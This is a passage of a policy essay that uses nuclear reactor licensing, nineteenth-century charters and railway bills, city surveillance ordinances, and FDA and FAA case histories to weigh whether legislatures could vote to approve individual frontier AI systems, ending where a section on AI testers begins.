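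The federal government could give the state binding instructions on how to apply the Atomic Energy Act. In 1988 it used this power to stop further safety studies the state had planned. The state sued, and in May 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a state must obey such an instruction even if it thinks the instruction is wrong. The ruling did not produce a license, though, because the state still had to complete its own review and could take its time.

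In March 1991 the federal government and its industrial partners gave up on the reactor. Belgium and the Netherlands had agreed to pay 470 million marks each, but their parliaments had no say. On March 25 two Dutch Labour members of parliament, Feenstra and Zijlstra, asked their government whether anyone had told it that the reactor would not get its licenses (*Vragen van de leden Feenstra en K. Zijlstra*, 1991).

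The SNR-300 was supposed to cost about 1.5 billion marks. The 1983 financing plan totalled 6.5 billion marks (about €3.3 billion at the official conversion rate), nearly half of it from the federal research ministry. The site is now an amusement park called Wunderland Kalkar, according to UWZ-Archiv.

Parliament's second vote caused little of the delay. The Bundestag lifted its reservation two and a half years before the plant was finished, so the reservation never kept a finished reactor idle. Consultants who examined the project in 1982 traced the delays to the nuclear parts of the plant, above all to the demand that it survive a Bethe-Tait accident. The reservation may have made investors more cautious, since companies contributed much more money after the change of government, but Kohl's ministers also pressed them harder.

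A refusal in December 1982 would probably have ended the project more than eight years earlier and saved a good part of the money. Approval had much less effect than a refusal would have had, because an authority that answered to different voters still had to agree. The three main AI bills in the US Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, so a state might also block a developer that had federal approval.

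### Finland votes before anyone builds

Finland's parliament votes much earlier, before a company can get a construction license. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wants to build a reactor first applies to the government for a "decision in principle" that the plant is in line with the overall good of society.

Two bodies can stop the application before the government weighs it. The council of the municipality where the plant would stand has an absolute veto, which it can use for any reason. The national safety authority, STUK, makes a preliminary assessment, and the government cannot go ahead if STUK finds that the company could not build the plant safely. The government then considers the need for the plant, the suitability of the site and the plans for nuclear waste.

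If the government says no, the application fails without a vote in parliament. If it says yes, parliament can confirm or cancel the decision but cannot change it. The company must still get a construction license and later an operating license from the government, and STUK examines the design in detail for each.

| Date of vote | Plant | For and against | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 1993 | A fifth Finnish reactor | 90–107 | Parliament rejected it; the industry applied again in 2000 |
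| May 24, 2002 | Olkiluoto 3 | 107–92 | Began regular production in April 2023, about 14 years late |
| July 1, 2010 | Olkiluoto 4 | 120–72 | The company never applied for a construction license, and the approval lapsed |
| July 1, 2010 | Fennovoima's first reactor | 121–71 | The company changed its plans and needed a new vote |
| December 5, 2014 | The same project, with a Russian reactor | 115–74 | The company canceled the contract in May 2022 |

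In 1993, the Finnish parliament rejected a reactor that the government had approved, even though the government had a majority. The Bundestag never refused in well over 200 votes on troops. But most Finnish parties allowed a free vote on nuclear power, and the government did not stake its survival on the result. Refusal also cost fairly little because construction had not started. At Kalkar, the partners had already committed about 3.7 billion marks by the time the Bundestag took its second vote.

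The refusal lasted nine years. In 2002 a new parliament approved a fifth reactor by 15 votes, and the Greens left the government in protest. They left another government in 2014 over the Russian reactor. Both coalitions survived, which may be why Finnish governments can risk losing such votes or splitting over them.

Fennovoima's case raised the question of when a change to an approved project requires a new vote, which would come up constantly with AI. In 2010 parliament approved a reactor from one of several possible suppliers. The company later chose a smaller reactor from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, which was not one of those suppliers. The government decided that the change required a supplementary decision, and parliament voted again. An AI developer that changes its underlying model has arguably changed its product far more than Fennovoima did.

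In the 2014 vote, parliament also had to decide a question of values, as legislatures should. Russia had annexed Crimea that March, and opponents warned against depending on a Russian state company for electricity. Parliament accepted the risk by a comfortable margin. Fennovoima dropped Rosatom just over two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, citing long delays and the risks from the war. Elected members had the right to judge the risk of relying on Russia, but they were no better at judging it than anyone else.

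Finland's parliament has been much more united about nuclear waste, which needs the same kind of decision. In 2001 it approved a deep repository near the Olkiluoto plant by 159 votes to 3. The local council wanted it, and the waste already existed, so refusing the repository would not have removed the danger.

Finnish authorities have been preparing to replace the 1987 act, partly to suit small reactors that a factory could build in series. One option is for STUK to assess a design separately from any site, so that later copies need less work. The current procedure fits a country that considers a large reactor every few years. If a city wanted five identical small reactors for heating, it would make little sense for parliament to repeat the full debate for each one.

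### Switzerland lets voters have the last word

In Switzerland, a new nuclear plant needs a general license, which fixes its site, purpose and main features. The government grants the license, but parliament must approve it. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, opponents can then force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

No Swiss reactor has gone through this procedure. Electricity companies applied for three general licenses in 2008, and the government suspended the applications days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. In 2017 voters approved an energy law that bans general licenses for new reactors. The government proposed lifting the ban in 2025.

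An earlier version of the general license, without the referendum, led to a result similar to Kalkar's. Parliament approved a reactor at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, in 1985, ten years after protesters had occupied the site. Local opposition continued, and in 1988 leading politicians who had supported the plant proposed abandoning it. The federal government paid the owners 350 million francs in compensation. A referendum might have settled the matter sooner, but it might also have imposed the plant on a region that did not want it, a problem the Finnish municipal veto addresses more directly.

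### Speed, expertise and refusal

Parliaments have handled these votes reasonably fast. After a government decision, Finland's parliament took about seven months to vote in 1993, four in 2002, and under three in both 2010 and 2014. At Kalkar, the revived commission took 15 months, which included 16 full meetings on the reactor, 11 days of hearings and a trip to American laboratories. The Bundestag then took about ten weeks. These periods are short compared with the ten or twenty years it takes to plan and build a reactor, but 15 months could be most of a frontier AI system's commercial life.

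Finland also makes better use of experts than the Bundestag did. STUK decides whether the plant could be safe and members of parliament decide whether they want it, so they do not have to choose between two teams of physicists. The weakness is that STUK makes its assessment before the detailed design exists. At Olkiluoto 3, builders and regulators spent years after the vote on faults in the concrete, the welding and the control system. Parliament had approved a type of reactor and a company's promise to build it well, and relied on STUK to hold the company to that promise.

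This division of labor could work for AI only if an agency could do STUK's part. STUK can compare a proposed reactor with decades of operating experience and written safety requirements. An agency assessing an AI model has much less of either, and its experts might disagree as widely as GRS and its critics did. Legislators would then face the same choice as the Kalkar commission, which mostly sided with the experts it already trusted.

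### Where AI differs from a reactor

The Finnish parliament voted on reactors five times in 21 years. Anthropic and OpenAI deployed three frontier systems within about five weeks in the summer of 2026. Members who see one application every few years can hold hearings and learn the subject, but they could not give that much attention to a new model every month.

Legislators would also find it harder to time a vote on an AI system than on a reactor. Engineers can predict most of a reactor's behavior from its design, so Finland can vote before construction starts, when most of the money has yet to be spent. Nobody knows in detail what an AI model can do until the developer has trained it. Legislators who voted before training would have to guess at the model's abilities. If they waited, they could use test results, but the developer would already have spent the money, and its investors, staff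 and future customers would all be pressing for approval, as the builders of the SNR-300 did in 1982.

Refusing to approve an AI model would also achieve less than refusing a reactor. When Finland's parliament rejected a fifth reactor in 1993, the reactor was not built, but a model that a legislature refuses to release already exists. The developer could offer it in another country or keep using it internally, unless the law covered internal use too, and a thief could copy it. Even a finished reactor, by contrast, is harmless until someone loads the fuel and starts it, so the state could keep the SNR-300 switched off by withholding a license.

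Finally, the people of Eurajoki, where the Olkiluoto plant stands, would suffer most from an accident there and also get the plant's jobs and tax revenue, so it makes sense to ask them first. No town has a comparable stake in an AI model, whose misuse could hurt people anywhere.

Like nuclear reactors, the giant data centers that train and run AI models have neighbors, fixed sites and long construction times. There are also far fewer data centers than models. Finland's procedure would fit them fairly well. However, a vote on a data center would decide how much computing power a company can have and where, but not which models it may run there.

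## What happens when there are many votes: private acts and police technology

Finland's parliament could give each reactor a full debate because it voted on so few of them. Other legislatures have taken on hundreds of individual decisions in a single year. In the nineteenth century, American states passed a separate law to create each company, and Britain authorized its railways the same way. More recently, several American cities have required the police to get council approval before acquiring surveillance technology, some of which runs on AI.

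### One law for each company

In the early United States, a business could become a corporation only if the state legislature passed a special law, called a charter. *Corporation formation in the antebellum United States in comparative context* (Sylla and Wright, 2013) counts 22,419 businesses that states chartered this way between 1790 and 1860, about 320 a year. Demand could rise suddenly. *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt, 2017) notes that New York chartered 25 manufacturing companies in 1809 and 1810, after three in all the years before.

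A legislature could put almost any terms in a charter, including a monopoly. Wallis gives several examples in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption* (2005). New Jersey gave one railroad the exclusive right to the route between New York and Philadelphia in return for a large block of its stock. The political machine that ran New York granted bank charters only to its allies. Arkansas chartered a bank, funded it with state bonds and then let two powerful families control it.

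States also made money from charters. By the 1830s a tax on bank capital supplied more than half of Massachusetts's revenue, and for three decades Pennsylvania got over 30% of its revenue from bank charter fees and dividends on bank stock. A charter was worth more if few competitors had one, so a state that sold charters had a reason to refuse new applicants, even sound ones.

Pennsylvania's legislature may have taken this practice furthest, and it left a very full record. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2025), in *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties*, quote a count by Charles Gibbons, a founder of the state's Republican Party. By his count, the legislature passed 81 general laws in 1868 and as many as 1,274 acts for particular people, companies or places. Some of these acts changed a person's name or granted a divorce.

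From 1844, the Pennsylvania House set aside one day a week for private bills and passed large numbers of them without debate. A single objection removed a bill from that day's list and effectively killed it. But members rarely objected, because the bill's sponsor could do the same to them, and hardly anyone examined the bills. One senator, asking for help against a bill that hurt his district, reminded his colleagues that he had never opposed a local bill of theirs. Governors vetoed less than one percent of these bills in the late 1860s.

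Gibbons also said that hundreds of the acts involved companies seeking favors through bribery. He was speaking to a club full of industrialists and financiers who had benefited from such acts, so Lamoreaux and Wallis doubt that corporate corruption was his audience's real concern. Legislators also reportedly introduced "pinch" bills, which threatened a business until it paid them to drop the bill. Historians find these stories hard to confirm, but business leaders increasingly complained about what the system cost them. A legislature that voted on individual AI models could use the same tactic, since a bill to revoke a model's approval would frighten its developer even if it was unlikely to pass.

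### Why the states turned to general laws

Under a general incorporation law, founders file a certificate with a government office, and their company exists once the office records it. New York passed one for manufacturers in 1811. It listed the permitted industries and limited each company to $100,000 in capital and twenty years of existence. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois followed with their own laws but later repealed them. Most states adopted lasting general incorporation laws only from the mid-1840s onward, after a financial crisis.

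Wallis explains the connection through the way legislators judge a large project. A representative whose district would get a benefit *b* from a canal, and would pay a share *t* of its total cost *C*, supports the canal if

*b > t × C*

Suppose a canal costs $10 million and ten districts split the cost equally. If three districts would gain $5 million each and the others nothing, the canal is worth $15 million but loses the vote seven to three. Its supporters can win more votes by adding projects for other districts, a form of vote trading known as logrolling. They can also make the canal look free by borrowing the money and promising that its profits will repay the debt.

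In the 1820s and 1830s, states often chartered a bank or company with special privileges and backed it with state bonds. A depression began in 1839, and by the summer of 1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida had defaulted. Twelve states wrote new constitutions over the next decade. Eleven of them both required general incorporation laws and made it harder for the state to borrow, and the twelfth did neither. This is good evidence for Wallis's view that voters wanted to stop these financial deals and weren't just disgusted by favoritism.

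General laws alone did not stop the favors. Pennsylvania passed one for manufacturers in 1849, but most new companies still went to the legislature for a special charter because the general law restricted their borrowing, land ownership and purchases of stock in other companies. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2021) argue in *States, Not Nation* that the real change came when states banned special acts in their constitutions. Indiana's 1851 constitution prohibited them in a long list of categories and required general laws wherever possible. General laws rose from 8% of the bills Indiana passed in 1850 to 65% in 1855.

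Pennsylvania followed in 1874, for less noble reasons than the speeches suggested. Local politicians had used private acts to build their own followings, and the Republican bosses wanted to rein in those politicians. The reform worked, and the main Republican faction dominated the state for decades.

Congress never accepted a similar limit. For nearly a century after Indiana's reform, it used private bills to exempt favored people and companies from its general laws. It cut the practice back in 1946 but did not end it. In the Abscam scandal of 1980, an FBI sting caught several congressmen taking bribes in return for promising a private immigration bill for a fictitious sheik.

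Any general law on AI has the weakness that Congress can later make exceptions to it. Congress could require every frontier developer to pass the same safety tests and then, a year later, exempt one company in a paragraph of a spending bill. The Constitution prohibits Congress from punishing a named company by statute, but it has no general rule against statutes that favor one.

When states gave up special charters, they also lost the power to bargain with each company over its terms, refuse one they distrusted or sell a monopoly to keep taxes down. According to a Cato Institute brief, general laws opened incorporation to many small and medium-sized businesses but did not prevent railroads from gaining market power. Most states then set up commissions to limit what railroads could charge, and passed antitrust laws. So they replaced individual votes with a general rule and, for the most powerful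 companies, an expert regulator.

A general law was not always fairer, either. Hilt found that states without one typically granted special charters very freely, while some Southern states' general laws excluded certain groups or let an official reject anyone for any reason.

### Seven hundred railway bills

British legislators also received a very large number of requests but examined them much more carefully. A railway company needed a private act of Parliament before it could build, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. According to UK Parliament's history of the period, members considered more than 700 railway bills in 1846, and workers had to put up temporary wooden committee rooms outside the building.

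The whole House of Commons normally discussed every private bill. *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) describes a faster method, devised in 1844 by a committee under William Gladstone, a future prime minister. A central committee sorted the railway bills into groups of competing lines and sent each group to a panel of five members. Panelists had to declare that neither they nor their constituents had an interest in any of the lines. They heard from the promoters, engineers, and local supporters and opponents, much as a court would. The median panel in 1845 sat for eight working days, and the full House then approved almost everything the panels recommended.

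In the 1845 session, 46 panels dealt with 210 bills, and a year later 67 panels dealt with 508. The Commons approved about half of the applicants. A legislature can therefore decide hundreds of cases quickly and refuse many of them, at least if it leaves each decision to a few members and the rest accept the result.

The results were still poor. Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* (1859), an official account by an army engineer, lists the miles of railway Parliament authorized in each year of the boom and what had become of them by the end of 1858.

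| Year | Miles authorized | Open by end of 1858 | Abandoned | Neither open nor abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,389 | 56 | 255 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 2,214 | 1,065 | 1,259 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 317 | 439 | 598 |

Companies had opened 88% of the mileage Parliament approved in 1845, 49% of that approved in 1846 and only 23% of that approved in 1847. The collapse of the boom explains much of the decline, because investors ran out of money and the last companies to get permission were the least likely to finish. But Parliament's procedure made the problem worse. Each panel judged whether the lines in its own group were worth building, without asking whether the country could pay for all of them at once. Prime Minister Robert Peel raised that question in January 1846, when he doubted whether Parliament should let railways take so much capital from everything else.

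Separate votes on AI systems would have the same weakness. Each new system might look acceptable compared with the last one, while legislators never debated the total effect on jobs or the electricity supply.

The procedure was also expensive. Galton put parliamentary and legal expenses at about 6% of what companies spent on construction, which is roughly £2,000 per mile of open railway.

### Trading votes on railways

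The panels complied with the rules on conflicts of interest. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage checked the panels against lists of investors and the routes of the proposed lines, and found no member judging a railway in which he had a recorded interest. But members could still trade favors. In 1847 *The Sun*, a London newspaper, described how a member for Yorkshire might judge a Cornish bill while a member for Cornwall judged a Yorkshire one, so each could help the other.

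The two economists looked for such trades with a simple piece of matrix algebra. One table, *O*, records which member judged which company, and another, *V*, records which member had an interest in which company. Multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives

*M = O × V′*

Each entry in *M* is the number of railways that one member judged and another member wanted. Two members could have traded if each judged at least one railway that the other wanted. The economists also included circles of three, in which the first member could help the second, the second the third, and the third the first. They then tested whether a member's railways did better when those of his possible trading partners did better, allowing for party, business connections and other characteristics.

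By one estimate, vote trading accounts for nearly a quarter of the railways approved. The companies that benefited from the trading were worth less on the stock market than comparable ones, and investors lost a total of between a third of a percent and one percent of Britain's GDP at the time.

The evidence is indirect, because no panel recorded how its members voted and nobody left a written list of deals. But members chose their investments long before they knew which panel they would join, so they could not have arranged these opportunities. According to the economists' simulations, any interests that members hid would make the estimate too low.

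As president of the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, Gladstone had also hired engineers to report on the merits of each railway before Parliament considered it. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage say that Parliament refused to follow the reports. But Lord Dalhousie, who was in charge of the department by July 1845, told the House of Lords that the Commons had confirmed the department's view on 123 of the 151 schemes that both had decided, and had directly reversed it on only six (Hansard, *Railways and the Board of Trade*).

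Dalhousie was defending his own department, but his numbers were specific. He still announced that it would stop judging the merits of railways, partly because of "the feeling which had been evinced by Parliament." He assured both houses that they would no longer have reason to think the department was invading their powers. It stopped its reports before the busiest year of the boom, when members could have used them most. A legislature can evidently resent expert advice it mostly agrees with, which is a bad sign for any plan to have Congress vote on AI systems after an agency tests them.

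Parliament did better when it considered many proposals together. In 1864 it received 259 proposals for underground lines in and around London. The two houses appointed one joint committee, which advised against many of the proposals and recommended what became the Circle Line.

### Asking the council before buying police technology

American cities began to require votes on police technology after several police departments acquired it quietly. Seattle's police bought drones with a federal grant before most council members knew about them, and the mayor canceled the program in 2013 after protests. Oakland planned a surveillance center that would have combined camera feeds and other data from across the city. San Diego's council approved thousands of new streetlights in 2016 to save energy and study traffic. The lights contained cameras, and in 2018 the police began using the footage in investigations.

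The San Diego council had voted on the streetlights without being told what it was voting on. City ordinances on surveillance therefore regulate the information that comes before a vote as well as the vote itself. Aaron Swartz Day's *Berkeley Surveillance Ordinance Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the steps in a typical ordinance. The city must give public notice and hold a debate before it seeks funding. Elected officials must decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including any harm to civil liberties, and approve an enforceable policy on how the police may use the technology. Reviews continue after the purchase.

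Seattle's 2017 ordinance requires a detailed impact report on each technology, followed by public comment, an assessment by a community working group and a council vote. Oakland's ordinance sends each proposal first to a standing Privacy Advisory Commission, which grew out of the dispute over the surveillance center. CityLab (2019) described it as possibly the most aggressive municipal privacy board in the country. The commission negotiates the wording of each policy with the police before the council sees it, but it can only advise.

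San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, with a similar advisory board. The ordinance covered technology already in use as well as new purchases, and gave city departments one year to get everything approved. Departments then found more than 300 technologies that seemed to need a vote. In 2023 the council extended the deadline by three years, and in early 2024 it narrowed the ordinance at the request of Mayor Todd Gloria. City officials argued that the original definition included many routine tools that posed little risk to privacy, and that departments might have to switch off useful equipment during the review. Privacy advocates objected that the exemptions went too far.

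San Diego's main mistake was probably how it defined surveillance technology. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that it is hard to write a definition broad enough to cover future inventions and narrow enough for a city to apply. The ordinances commonly start with any electronic device, hardware or software that can collect certain kinds of information, which can include a lot of ordinary office equipment. A law requiring votes on "AI systems" would run into this problem even sooner, since so much ordinary software now contains some AI.

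Seattle had a much shorter list, of nearly thirty existing technologies, but still took about five years to work through it. The police could keep using the equipment during the review, so the delay did them little harm and gave critics little protection.

### Approvals, refusals and changes

Outright refusals under these ordinances appear to be rare, although nobody seems to have compiled a full count of councils' decisions. Seattle's council seems to have approved every technology on its original list. In 2024 it also approved street cameras and a center where police can watch live video, although its working group had advised against them. San Diego's council overruled its own privacy board in 2023 to approve 500 streetlight cameras with automatic license plate readers. Oakland's council approved a new contract for license plate readers in December 2025 against its commission's advice.

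Some of the clearest refusals happened without such an ordinance. *Statement by Nicole A. Ozer*, written for the ACLU of California, reports that Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City turned down contracts for license plate readers with a company that shared data with federal immigration authorities. A council that votes on a large contract can already say no, so a surveillance ordinance adds most when the equipment is free, cheap or hidden inside another purchase, as San Diego's cameras were.

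The ordinances have had more effect on the conditions of use. Under them, cities have written rules on how long the police may keep data, who may see it and whether other agencies may have copies, often for technologies that previously had no public rules. DeGroff and Cahn (2021) found in *New CCOPS on the Beat* that early compliance seemed to give the public more insight into police technology and cities more control over it. Cahn runs an organization that campaigns for such laws, but the claim is fairly modest.

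Requiring police to publish policies without a vote may do less than requiring a vote. New York City's police must post an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology, but they don't need the council's approval. The city's inspector general for the police reported in 2022 that many of the policies used the same general language and grouped different technologies together. The people writing Seattle's longer reports had to answer questions from a working group and a council committee, so they had more reason to be specific.

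Police departments can also argue that a use is not new. During protests in 2020, San Francisco police got live access to hundreds of private cameras belonging to a downtown business district, without the vote that the city's 2019 ordinance seemed to require. Activists sued, but a judge ruled for the city in 2022 because the police had used the same network at an earlier event and the ordinance temporarily allowed existing uses to continue. If an AI law exempted systems already in use, agencies could make the same argument whenever they found a new purpose for one of those systems.

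### California's rule on military equipment

Local ordinances leave gaps where a city or county hasn't passed one. SB 1186, a California bill to extend them statewide, failed. *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology* reports that this left many residents of unincorporated areas without this kind of oversight. The legislature later passed a statewide rule for a different category, military equipment, which includes armored vehicles, some weapons, drones and ground robots. That law, AB 481, has been in force since January 2022.

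Under AB 481, a police department must write a policy that describes each type of equipment, its cost, its purposes and the rules for using it. The department posts the policy at least 30 days before a public hearing, and the city council then votes on it as an ordinance. The council may approve only if it finds that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would be as safe, and that the policy will protect the public's welfare and civil rights. A department had to start this process by May 2022 for equipment it already had. If the council did not approve within 180 days, the police had to stop using that equipment until it did.

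Under AB 481, the police department reports each year on how it used the equipment, and the council votes on whether to renew the ordinance. This makes the ordinance a standing mandate with a one-year term, like a German troop mandate, except that one vote covers a whole inventory. A council can approve dozens of items in one evening, which avoids San Diego's backlog, but a single alarming sentence can easily go unnoticed in a long policy.

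### The San Francisco robot votes

The San Francisco police had 17 remote-controlled robots, 12 of them working, which they used mainly to inspect bombs and look into dangerous places. Nobody had proposed giving the robots guns, but AB 481 required a written policy, so the city had to decide what they could do. Aaron Peskin, a member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, added a line to the draft that barred using robots as force against any person. The police replaced it with a line allowing robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. They had in mind a robot carrying explosives, like the one the Dallas police used in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

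On November 29, 2022, after about two hours of debate, the supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. They added a rule that only a few senior officers could authorize such an attack. The vote became international news, and protesters gathered at City Hall the following Monday.

A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes by the board, and the second is usually a formality. On December 6 the supervisors reversed themselves on the second vote, again by 8 to 3. They banned the use of robots to kill, at least for now, and sent the question back to a committee. Some said publicly that they regretted their first vote.

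In that week, the supervisors learned how strongly people objected, but nothing new about the robots. Elected members are well placed to act on such objections, which an expert agency might have ignored. The reversal also depended on timing, because the city had a week between the two votes and the police had no armed robot ready to use in between.

Oakland's police had considered something similar that autumn. While negotiating their own AB 481 policy with a civilian oversight body, they discussed loading a robot with live shotgun rounds for emergencies. They dropped the idea after the civilian members objected and the press reported it, so the city council never had to vote on it. A tally of votes would leave out Oakland's case, although the duty to seek approval changed the outcome just as much as it did in San Francisco.

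In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened the approval requirement for police by passing Proposition E, which lets the police try a new surveillance technology for a year before they submit a policy to the board. They can keep using it after that unless the board disapproves. The measure replaced approval in advance with a possible veto afterward, the same change that the AI OVERWATCH Act made to the earlier bill on chip exports.

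### Volume, opponents and favors

Organized opposition, as well as the number of cases, helps explain these differences. Britain's Parliament examined hundreds of railway bills and rejected half of them, while Pennsylvania's legislature passed a thousand private acts a year with almost no scrutiny. A British panel usually heard from someone with a strong reason to object, such as a landowner or rival railway, who could afford lawyers and engineers. Most of Pennsylvania's bills had no organized opponent. City privacy boards provide a critic by law, so councils don't have to wait for one to appear, but council members can ignore the boards.

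Votes on AI systems would draw well-funded opponents, since every frontier developer has rivals. These rivals would provide some scrutiny, but they mostly want to delay a competitor and would have little interest in pointing out a danger that their own systems share. A legislature would still need its own critics, like the minority staff in O'Keefe's proposed research office.

Legislators can trade votes only when each wants something from the others. Members of Parliament each wanted a different railway, and Pennsylvania's legislators each wanted different private bills, so they could all gain by voting for one another's. City council members have less to trade, because they deal with one police department and get little from approving a camera in return for a drone. Most AI models aren't tied to a legislator's district, but data centers are, and members of Congress often trade votes across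 subjects. A senator whose state hoped for a large data center would find it hard to vote against the model that would run there.

Congress would also have to limit the number of votes by how it defines a deployment that needs approval. A few frontier releases a season would be far fewer than San Diego's 300 technologies, but if every new version or every government use needed its own vote, members would soon need a separate calendar like the one the House uses for private bills. They would probably then pass most of the approvals without reading them, as Pennsylvania's legislators did.

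## Who understands the system being approved?

Even a legislature with time to read every approval would have to understand what it read. Supporters of delegating approval to agencies say that specialists can understand a new AI system and legislators can't. But Congress once employed its own technical specialists and chose to let them go. Agencies with thousands of experts have also made serious mistakes, sometimes because they relied too heavily on the company they were checking.

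### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it wouldn't have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw it. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. It published roughly 750 studies in all.

For a typical study, OTA assembled a panel of people from industry, universities and campaign groups. The report then described what each policy option would probably do and left the choice to Congress. In 1983, for example, OTA found very little evidence that lie detector tests worked for screening job applicants. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way.

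OTA also made enemies. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, wrote that President Reagan's planned missile shield had almost no chance of fully protecting the country. The Pentagon wanted OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. Some Republicans still resented this a decade later.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink Congress. They complained that the Office of Technology Assessment's studies often took up to two years and repeated work available elsewhere. The House briefly voted to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final budget paid only for closing it, and it shut in September 1995. This saved about one percent of what Congress spent on itself. But the complaint about speed was fair, and it would matter even more for frontier AI systems.

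Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA just by funding it. A House committee proposed $6 million for this in 2019, without success. Instead, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team that year and has since expanded it to more than a hundred people. The team has published several studies of AI but doesn't appear to test frontier models before release, one of the jobs O'Keefe wants his Congressional AI Research Office to do.

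The Bundestag has had its own technology assessment office (TAB) since 1990. The opposition first asked for one in 1973, but for years the governing parties saw little reason to pay for advice that would mostly help their opponents. TAB has only about a dozen researchers and has published around 200 reports. Its best-known report, from 2011, described how quickly water, food and medical care would fail in a long power cut.

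All the parliamentary groups have to agree on the topics studied by TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, so no group can easily call it partisan. TAB also studies whole technologies and seldom has to judge a single product. The inquiry commission on the Kalkar nuclear plant had to judge a single reactor, and its experts split into two camps.

Nobody seems to publish a regular count of congressional staff with technical training. The most quoted figure comes from Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. About a decade ago, he could find only seven people with formal technical training among some 3,500 legislative staff. The number has certainly grown, partly because TechCongress has since placed about a hundred fellows. Among members, Jay Obernolte is very unusual in having a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

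Outside foundations often pay for the fellows that legislatures borrow as experts. In 2023, critics objected that one of these foundations, Open Philanthropy, was funding AI policy fellows while it had ties to leading AI companies. Legislatures, like agencies, have to ask who is paying the experts they borrow.

### Drug approval and aducanumab

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the agency most often suggested as a model for AI licensing. Much of its reputation comes from reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

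In the late 1980s the FDA took well over two years, on average, to review a new drug. Since 1992 companies have paid it fees, and in return it aims to decide most applications within ten months, or six for urgently needed drugs. For entirely new drugs, that period begins after a 60-day initial check. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees fund about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The money made the FDA much faster. From 2001 to 2010 its first review took about ten months, compared with twelve at its European counterpart.

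The deadlines may have done harm. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. The researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion.

The law that allows the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry. This end date puts pressure on the FDA, which would lose much of its staff if Congress let the fees lapse, whereas an end date in a war powers law would put pressure on the president.

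This kind of dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture can happen without bribes, when officials spend so much time with a company's scientists that they begin to see its problems as their own. The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab looks like an example.

The drug's maker, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial but not helped in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the better trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain.

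The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used a route called accelerated approval, which requires only an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug did remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The agency had not asked its advisers about this route, and three of them resigned. Investigators for two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The agency and the company had also written a joint briefing document for the advisers.

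The FDA's defenders can point out that patient groups wanted aducanumab as much as Biogen did, and that a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed Alzheimer's modestly in a large trial. So FDA officials may have been partly right about amyloid. But the evidence for aducanumab itself was poor, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit for this work. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing chose and paid the people in the unit.

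For each new aircraft, the manufacturer writes certification plans that explain how it will prove that every system meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to review and which to delegate to the manufacturer. It first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By late 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. At first MCAS worked only at high speed, but in 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The FAA officials in charge of pilot training didn't know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

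MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess it independently. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and withheld information, and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient." The committee also published a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work reported feeling undue pressure.

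Another panel, appointed by the transportation secretary, was more favorable, concluding that delegation basically worked and that the MAX would not have been safer without it. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that it would need 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. U.S. airlines also went from February 2009 to January 2025 under this system without a crash that killed large numbers of people.

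Congress's record on the MAX is not much better than the FAA's. Less than four weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate even more. It tightened the rules in 2020, but in a December 2022 spending bill it lifted a deadline that would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit alerts on two new versions of the plane.

### How much the AI testers can do

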